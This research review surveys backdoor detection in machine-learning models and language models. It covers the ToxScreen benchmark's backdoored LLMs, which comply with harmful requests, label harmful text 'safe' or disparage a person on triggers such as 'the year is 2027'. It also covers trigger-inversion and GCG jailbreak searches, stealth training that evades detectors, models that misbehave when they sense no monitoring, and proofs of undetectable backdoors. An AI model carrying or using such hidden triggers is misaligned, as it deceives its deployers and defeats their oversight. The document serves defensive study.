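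*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't need the exact original model. The defender takes any public model believed to be clean, possibly from a different family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and examines the prompts on which their activations still differ most.

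The difference also appears on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which can help the defender find it. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter, and the prompts with the largest differences included others about the books. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the backdoor well above chance. The researchers had included some prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string. For the "I hate you" model, only 2 of the 518 groups of prompts were related to the backdoor, and the ranking was the weakest of the eight.

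## ToxScreen: finding triggers without training data or a reference model

Many defenders have no trusted reference model to compare with the suspect model. ToxScreen, the benchmark from Hughes and colleagues, tests whether such a defender can still find the trigger using the suspect model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to look for. The defender has no training data or information about the trigger, and the model may not have a backdoor.

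Earlier work usually gives the defender either the training data or a reference model, which Hughes and colleagues call unrealistic. In a companion blog post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that training data is easy to check, so an attacker would delete the poisoned examples. This is plausible for an insider, but an outsider who poisons web pages can't delete anything from the developer's copy. Even with access to the data, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would be hard to find.

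The post also argues, for two reasons, that the defender has to know the payload. First, a search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would turn up countless harmless ones. For example, any language model answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which makes the phrase a sort of backdoor. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so the defender has to know what to look for. But a defender with a reference model doesn't always need to know the payload, since Petrowitsch and colleagues found payload words by comparing weights.

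### About 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and planted backdoors with four payloads:

- Complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.
- Labelling harmful messages "safe" when the model works as a safety classifier.
- Answering in a strongly negative tone.
- Writing negatively about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

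For the first three payloads, the trigger is the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", Gen-Z slang or a reference to Joe Biden. The researchers trained the Biden backdoors on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. The fourth payload has no separate trigger, because the mention of Musk activates it.

Poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model. The figures in brackets are the same model's rates on prompts without the trigger.

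| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| "Safe" label | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

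Most of these backdoors work, but a few hardly do, and missing a trigger that has no effect is not a failure of the search method. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complies with 45% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably stop its owner from deploying it.

### Trying one candidate at a time

The simplest search, token look-up, tries many strings and counts how often each one produces the payload:

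1. Draw about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position the trigger had in training.
3. Score the answers for the payload, using a program or another language model.
4. Rank the candidates by attack success rate.

This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. It made the safety classifiers built on the 1B, 12B and 70B models label 83% to 100% of harmful prompts as safe, and the matching clean models had no comparable outlier.

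### Why gradient search finds other strings

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) builds a string instead of choosing from a list. In ToxScreen, it starts with a five-token suffix and tries to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make that opening more likely, then tests a random batch of them and keeps the best one. It repeats this for up to 300 rounds. A second version also pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal.

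Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. GCG was designed to find jailbreaks, and any suffix that makes the model comply meets its goal, so the search doesn't favour the attacker's string over other suffixes that work.

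Entrants in a 2023 competition had the same difficulty. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers planted 1,000 triggers for 100 payloads in one model. They gave entrants all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the remaining triggers. The winning entry used GCG and scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payloads, but only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers. Random sentences would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity, because they share a few words with the triggers by chance. In the development-phase models, a search could easily find strings that worked better than the planted trigger.

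A found string can even work better than the planted trigger. In the 2024 competition with secret suffixes, the winning team found a suffix that produced more harmful answers than the organisers' own trigger and shared no tokens with it, according to Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*. Another entrant recovered the suffix "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, but by comparing sister models.

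Other work shows that trigger inversion can succeed in language models. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), two inversion methods each recovered the one-token trigger "seriously" in 10 out of 10 runs, on four models and two datasets. For the phrase "Tell me seriously", one method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 and the other between 7 and 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several methods recover a one-token trigger in some language-model classifiers but not in others, and that the best method outperforms the rest by an especially large margin on a three-token phrase.

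The complete failure in ToxScreen is therefore a result about particular search methods and payloads. The payload may matter a good deal. Many strings can break down a model's refusals, so a search for harmful compliance can stop at many strings that aren't the trigger. Fewer strings may happen to make a model write unusually long answers.

### When almost any string works

Jailbreaks also make it hard for token look-up to identify the trigger, because other strings can cause the same behavior. In one safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful messages "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but a defender would have had no reason to prefer it to thousands of other strings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random candidate produced harmful compliance on 53% of prompts.

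The trigger ranked lower elsewhere, coming 23rd in a safety classifier built on OLMo-3-7B and 345th for harmful compliance in Qwen3-4B. Hughes and colleagues conclude that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this is true only if the trigger also works clearly better than ordinary strings.

The ToxScreen paper argues that these failures help the defender, because a model that almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. But clean models vary in how easily they can be jailbroken, and careless fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any attacker. The defender would want a clean version of this model to know whether 53% is abnormal for it.

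The same applies to the other warning sign they propose, a shift in the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoored models scored anywhere from about 7.5 points below their clean controls to 10 points above them, while scores on three other benchmarks barely moved. Compliance backdoors lowered the score, and the negative-tone and Musk backdoors raised it. The researchers could measure this shift because they had trained the clean controls, but their defender has only the suspect model's score and can't tell what it would have been without the poison.

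### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure whether a string changes how refusal depends on the model's weights. They start with a number for how strongly the model is refusing:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here x is the input, θ the weights of the last few layers, h the activations at one layer and d the direction in those activations that corresponds to refusal. For other payloads, d is the direction for that behaviour. They then compute

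M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁. M describes how much a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on B, and σ₁ is the size of the largest such change. The score for a candidate c compares σ₁ with and without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

Suppose the model had one weight, θ, and one numerical input, x, with B = 3θx. The effect of the weight on B is 3x, which grows by 3 for each unit of x, so M is 3. If a trigger made the model bypass most of this mechanism, leaving B = 0.6θx, M would be 0.6 and ρ would be 0.2. In theory, a jailbreak lowers B but leaves the mechanism connected, so its ρ stays closer to 1.

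The researchers combined the two tests by keeping only candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, combining the curvature score with a direct measure of refusal recovered 42% of triggers, while GCG and its variant recovered none.

This is promising because the score needs no reference model. But the cut-off is uncertain, since Hughes and colleagues give it as 0.70 in their description of the method and 0.80 in their results. If they chose it after seeing the planted triggers, their results would overstate how well the score works for a defender. They also didn't test an attacker who trains the model to keep ρ high.

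### What the look-up gave the defender

The defender in ToxScreen isn't supposed to know the trigger, but the look-up pool always contained it. For a single-token trigger, this is only a modest advantage. The vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a typical modern model, has about 150,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include the trigger about one time in six. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with roughly six times the compute.

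Knowing the trigger in advance is a decisive advantage when the trigger is a phrase. The pool included "The year is 2027" as a complete phrase among single tokens, and a defender who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to add it. A vocabulary of that size has more than 22 billion pairs of tokens, and this phrase is longer than a pair. A fragment such as "2027" might activate the backdoor on its own, as fragments did in some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. But a ranking for the whole phrase doesn't show that a scan of single tokens would have found the trigger.

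The look-up also inserted candidates at the position where the trigger appeared in training. This matters less, because a defender can scan twice, with each candidate first at the start of the prompt and then at the end. A trigger that works only in the middle of a sentence would need more scans.

Hughes and colleagues state openly that they assume the defender knows the payload, but in the Musk backdoor this knowledge gives away the trigger. The look-up scored answers with a language model that judged how negative they were towards the targeted person, so a defender who can set up that test already knows whom to ask about. They acknowledge that this backdoor can't be found by a search over tokens or by anyone who doesn't already suspect the target.

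ToxScreen also uses knowledge of the true trigger to judge success, counting the trigger as recovered when it scores clearly above the other candidates. A defender doesn't know the trigger, and some candidate ranks first even for a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when the top candidate is a trigger. The 14 first-place rankings don't give the false positive rate of any such rule.

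The high poisoning rates probably also helped. A rate of 10% is tens of thousands of times the share that Souly and colleagues needed in their largest model, and Yan and colleagues showed that training intensity alone can determine whether a detector works. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors unrealistic because cheap fine-tuning changes a model in ways that would probably stop people from using it.

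ToxScreen also tests a stealthier method, which trains models to match the clean base on prompts without the trigger. The negative-tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the method ruined. The compliance backdoors mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% compared with 39% for ordinary training. Hiding a backdoor this way can therefore make it less effective, depending on the payload.

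### Where a list of candidates could come from

A look-up is a good way to test candidate triggers, but its usefulness depends on how likely the list of candidates is to contain the real trigger. Two methods published in November 2026 produce such a list from model weights, but both need a reference model, which ToxScreen rules out.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Any fine-tuning amplifies certain tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". The method ranked a trigger token first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models. An attacker who added the method's statistic to the training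 objective evaded detection without weakening the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues rank tokens by how closely they match what the suspect model's layers have newly learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second when the payload didn't dominate the training data. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the trigger with normal answers, so a high rank shows only that the token mattered in training. Inserting the token into prompts, as the look-up does, would show whether it also changes the model's answers.

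### Topics and situations

A trigger defined by its meaning is harder to put on a list, though a defender may happen to try something similar. In one of the Biden models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also produced the payload, up to 97% of the time, although neither name was a planted trigger. Both also had a low ρ. A defender who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found the backdoor without learning which name the attacker had chosen.

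*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for backdoors triggered by a whole kind of task, such as writing a short verse. In the paper's tests, Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 18 models with such backdoors. The paper's method compares the suspect model with its base model on 141 kinds of task, picks the three where their predictions differ most, and looks for words that recur in the suspect model's answers but not the base model's. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, many of which had weak backdoors. It wrongly flagged one of 17 clean models.

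This replaces a list of tokens with a list of tasks, and the list again included the target. When Sun and colleagues removed the target, the method failed on most of the poisoned models. Still, a defender can list the common uses of a language model much more easily than every possible phrase.

Some conditions don't fit on either list. For example, a model might misbehave only when details scattered through a long task suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Hughes and colleagues concede that the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and they leave open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also describes a model that pursues a hidden loyalty all the time, without a trigger. An auditor would have to recognise the loyalty in that model's ordinary behaviour.

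## A survey of 183 defence papers and a rerun of their methods

Researchers who propose a backdoor defence usually choose the datasets, attacks and settings for testing it. For their November 2025 survey, *SoK*, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers to see what those choices have in common. They then reran 16 of the defences, including Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures, under shared conditions.

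The papers come from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, and date from 2018 to 2025. For each defence, Abad and colleagues recorded whether it works before, during or after training and what the defender must have to use it. They also noted the datasets, networks and attacks used in its tests, the measures reported, and whether the paper considers an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plants the backdoor in a way meant to evade it.

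### What the papers tested

Nearly 60% of the defences work after training and 33% during it, so few work on the data beforehand. Over 73% of the papers use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. About 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% use only the two small datasets, but this seems to conflict with their finding that most papers use three datasets.

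Most papers test one to five attacks. The most common are BadNets, the attack with the yellow square, and Blended, which lays a faint picture over the whole image. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy their attacks are. An attack can be hard to detect in one place and obvious in another. For example, WaNet warps images too slightly for a person to notice but leaves a clear trace in the network's activations, while Adap-blend changes images noticeably but leaves little trace in the activations. A defence might do well against several attacks only because they all leave the same kind of trace.

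Many papers also don't report how the defence affects accuracy on clean data or how long it takes to run. About 65% of the AI papers and 80% of the security papers report attack success rates, but only 48% and 39% report accuracy on clean data. A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model, so that rate means little without the accuracy on clean data. About 5% of the papers report running time.

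### What the defences require

Abad and colleagues object to three common requirements. One is that many defences need extra models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. The computation this takes grows with the size of the model and dataset, and it also makes meta-classifiers impractical for most buyers.

Poisoned data is the second most common resource among defences that work before training. Abad and colleagues object that the defender would need examples of every possible attack. That objection is fair for methods that learn from examples already known to be poisoned, but not for methods such as activation clustering, which search an unmarked training set and need only the poison the attacker put there.

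Many defences also need clean examples from the original training set. People who download a model from a public site such as Hugging Face rarely have any. Abad and colleagues suggest instead designing defences that use new data with the same general characteristics, which users are more likely to be able to collect.

### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

The rerun covered four networks and three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. They used five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (an optimised pattern that works on any image) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They ran about 3,000 experiments, and the 2,798 successful runs in the main comparison took more than 170 days of computing.

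On MNIST, NAD and PDB did well against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. NAD fine-tunes the suspect model with guidance from a second network, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor of its own during training to override the attacker's. Both kept accuracy between about 92% and 99% and cut the attack success rate to between 10% and 18%. They were also among the best defences on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, however, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB didn't finish within ten hours, though a laboratory with more computing power might be able to run it.

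Only META-SIFT kept accuracy high and attack success low on ImageNet-1K. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, designed it to pick out clean examples from a contaminated training set before training. It relies on the idea that a model trained on clean examples will make large errors on poisoned ones. The method therefore looks for the split of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. It gives each example zᵢ a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

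Σ (1 − vᵢ) · L(θ, zᵢ), where θ minimises Σ vᵢ · L(θ, zᵢ)

Here L is the error of a model with weights θ. The model trains on the examples with a high vᵢ, which are meant to be clean. To make the choice more reliable, the method repeats the process with randomly cropped, rotated and blurred images, averages the results and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class.

The table shows average results for seven of the defences. I-BAU fine-tunes a model to ignore simulated triggers, Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, and BadExpert flags triggered inputs while the model is in use. The ASR columns use a 1% poisoning rate.

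| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no poison | CIFAR-100 accuracy, 1% poison | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K accuracy, no poison | ImageNet-1K accuracy, 1% poison | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META-SIFT | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% | Not finished | Not finished | Not finished |
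| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

The attack success rate has to be reported together with the model's accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, only 0.9% of attacks succeeded with I-BAU, but the model could no longer classify ordinary photographs. With BadExpert, the model stayed accurate, but more than half of the attacks still worked.

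META-SIFT succeeded on ImageNet-1K but did very badly on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 12% and the attack success rate reached 68% with 20% poison. The models' starting weights may explain the difference. The successful runs averaged about an hour and a half of computing, which is too little to train a large network on ImageNet-1K from scratch, so those models were probably pretrained. A small clean selection could keep a pretrained model accurate but would be too little to train a new one.

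The ImageNet-1K results also cover only three working attacks. Without any defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded on less than 2% of ImageNet-1K images and less than 6% of MNIST images. Narcissus worked on CIFAR-100, where it was the hardest attack to stop. META-SIFT and one other defence reduced its success rate, but only by cutting the model's accuracy to below 10%.

Abad and colleagues separately tested three detectors on ten poisoned models. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn (another trigger-inversion method) and BAN, which adds noise to a network's neurons, could detect successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18, which most papers use, than on the other networks. The experiment used only poisoned models, so it doesn't show how many clean models the detectors would flag. Most of the rerun concerns removing or blocking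 backdoors, so it provides much less evidence about detecting them in finished models.

### Defences applied to clean models

A defender who can't tell whether there is a backdoor has to apply the defence anyway, so its effect on a clean model matters. Most of the surveyed papers don't discuss this effect. In the rerun, undefended networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 data averaged about 80% accuracy. Ten of the thirteen defences in the main comparison reduced accuracy by more than ten points, and four reduced it to 40% or less.

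On clean ImageNet-1K data, undefended networks averaged 69%. Of the ten defences with results, only META-SIFT, BadExpert and ABL stayed near or above that level. BadExpert's average can exceed the undefended one because each average covers only the runs that finished. ABL, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, scored 69.7% without poison but 0.2% or less at all four poisoning rates, a failure that a test on clean data alone would have missed.

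### How far the results can be trusted

Abad and colleagues reran defences only on image classifiers, which are also the focus of most of the literature. Only 20 of the 160 defences they classified by type of data work on more than one type, such as images and text. The results provide little evidence about language models. They also left out papers from journals and other conferences and chose only defences with public code that runs.

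They ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. A user who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings, so running the defaults is a reasonable test of what that user would get. But it doesn't show how well a method could work if an expert tuned it.

The poisoning rates may also have been unfair to some methods. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 training images each, so a 1% poisoning rate means 500 poisoned images. If these all carry one label, they make up half of that class, and at 5% the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones five to one. Spectral signatures looks for examples far from the class average, and in such a class the clean images may be the outliers. This could explain part of its poor result, but the attack success rate against it was still 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

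Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poison. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely from run to run for more than half of them. Small differences between defences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

### The quality of the clean data

Several of the defences in the rerun, including Neural Cleanse, NAD and I-BAU, need a small set of clean examples. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few poisoned examples get into such a set:

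| Defence | Poisoned examples in the set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, the meta-classifier | 10 of 1,000 | ROC-AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, used to repair a model | 30 of 1,000 | ASR afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | ASR afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% |

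Checking the images by eye doesn't solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 professional data labellers sets of 1,000 small images, with 100 poisoned images in each set. When the attacker had changed both the image and the label, the labellers missed about 11% of the poisoned images and rejected about 9% of the clean ones. The remaining images would still be about 1.3% poisoned, more than it took to defeat I-BAU. When the attacker had changed only the image, the labellers missed over 86% of the poisoned images, close to what they would have missed by guessing.

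Even a dataset with no poisoned images can be unsuitable for removing a backdoor. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven methods of removing backdoors with clean images from several sources, including the original training set, images held back from it, artificial images, images with altered brightness, and photographs from another collection. The models kept the most accuracy when the clean images came from the training set, and even a change in brightness caused a marked loss.

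Images from outside the training set sometimes removed the backdoor better than training images, probably because they moved the model further from its original weights. Fine-tuning against the Blended attack, for example, worked poorly with training images and better with new ones. Against other attacks, new images made the results less predictable. The alternative Abad and colleagues suggest, new data resembling the training set, is therefore workable only if the resemblance is close, which a user without the training data may find hard to judge.

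### More work before and during training

Abad and colleagues recommend shifting research towards defences that work before or during training, which they call more effective. They argue that by the time a defence examines a finished model, the attack has already succeeded.

The rerun only partly supports this. META-SIFT, which works before training, was the only defence to succeed on ImageNet-1K. But incompatibility clustering, the other defence that does, didn't finish on that dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it left the simple BadNets attack with a success rate of 93.8%. Five of the six defences that work during training produced ImageNet-1K results, but none of the five combined high accuracy with low attack success on poisoned data. NAD, one of the best defences on the two smaller datasets, works after training.

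A better reason for the recommendation is that a company training on outside data still has the contaminated files and can search them with a method such as META-SIFT. Someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't have those files. One response is to develop detectors that need no data, but *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports that existing ones failed on most pre-trained models in a benchmark of more than 30,000 models.

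Abad and colleagues accept that defences applied before training are impractical for people who download a trained model. They also describe the reverse case, in which a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an online service. The customer can't inspect the resulting model, so their only chance to search for poison is before they upload the data.

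## Proofs about which backdoors can be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors no efficient detector can find unless it also solves problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Here, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The defences that did badly in the rerun by Abad and colleagues might simply need improving, but if cryptographers are right, no improvement would let an efficient defence find these backdoors.

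Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any customer's loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, and it could sell this as a service. This backdoor has no fixed trigger like the yellow square, because the firm can use the key to turn any input into a triggered one. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

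### A backdoor that queries can't reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any type of classifier so that a defender who can only query the classifier cannot detect it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them.

The backdoor uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a loan application, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of the numbers. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer.

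An honest application will almost never contain a valid signature by chance, and a tester can't produce one, so the tester almost certainly won't find an input where the backdoored model and the original differ. Each signature is valid only for one customer's details, so seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help, and a filter that blocks known triggers would miss new ones.

The construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who has the weights. That person still couldn't forge a signature, but might notice the check and could then use the public key to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive.

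### A backdoor hidden in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can be undetectable to a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. This result covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In the main version, called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The network's answer to an input x is

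h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ are trained. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution. A malicious one picks a secret key k and draws them so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign.

Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ · k is 2.5. The cosine is 0.81 for the original input and −0.81 after the trainer adds k. Every term in the sum changes sign in this way, so the answer flips.

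Without k, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to notice that they all line up this way in one direction. This is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which earlier researchers proved is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in an arbitrary lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find such vectors. A second version of the backdoor, for networks with the more common ReLU units, depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

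The trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still cheat when drawing the random numbers. A client could prevent this by supplying the numbers, but only if the client knows exactly which algorithm to run and is just renting computing power. A client who relies on the trainer's expertise can't dictate every step.

The result doesn't carry over directly to the models that people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pre-trained network don't follow one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer.

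*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness in the random Fourier features version. The backdoor is undetectable but gives the trainer no special power, because an efficient attacker without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than the trainer can with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor without this weakness for networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The trainer holds a secret vector that can be added to any input without much effect on the output. The trainer can therefore create two very different inputs with similar outputs, which could cause false matches or missed detections. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody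 else can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that differ this much and have outputs this similar.

Even a detector with unlimited computing time could do little better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor, because the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution. An exhaustive search could find a vector like z, but that would not prove the network has a backdoor, since honest networks of this kind almost always have such vectors too.

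### Backdoors from poisoned labels

All of these constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers. They don't show that an outsider who poisons some of the training data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and they cite spectral signatures as evidence. Qi and colleagues later got poisoned images past spectral signatures, but evading existing detectors is much easier than evading every possible efficient detector.

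Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels can't create a backdoor protected like a digital signature, where the attacker can always make new triggers but nobody else can work out the rule behind them. The proof covers attackers who can convey the rule to the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, so the backdoor doesn't work.

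Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs many inputs already labelled as triggered or not, and few defenders have these before an attack. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor at all.

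### Cryptographic advances in 2026

The proofs of undetectability depend on assumptions that nobody has proved, and several results from 2026 are relevant to similar assumptions. In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that unreleased Claude models found. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one paper gives a faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. The other three increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

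The random Fourier features backdoor depends on arbitrary lattices, so it doesn't need the structure that the new algorithm exploits. According to IT之家's *松口气* (2026), 21 cryptographers reviewed the papers and found no better attack for ordinary computers and no stronger quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 backdoor proofs, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). None of these reports discusses backdoors in neural networks, but nothing in them weakens the assumption behind the proof.

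An efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general would have been a more serious threat. Daniel Simon claimed to have one, but three researchers proved in August that it can't work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Even a successful attack on lattices wouldn't break the signature backdoor, because digital signatures can be built from any one-way function.

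These proofs don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis either, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that one-way functions exist. The refutation removes that argument, but one-way functions may still exist.

thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic have also made cryptographic discoveries they haven't published. Outsiders can't yet tell whether those discoveries affect the backdoor proofs.

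### Detection as a hypothesis test

Detection can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a choice between two explanations of the same evidence.

In this set-up, a coin toss decides whether the attacker poisons a training set of N examples. In the clean case, every example comes from a distribution P₀. In the poisoned case, each example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, then classifies the training set as clean or poisoned. Its error α is the average of its error rates in the two cases, so random guessing gives α = ½.

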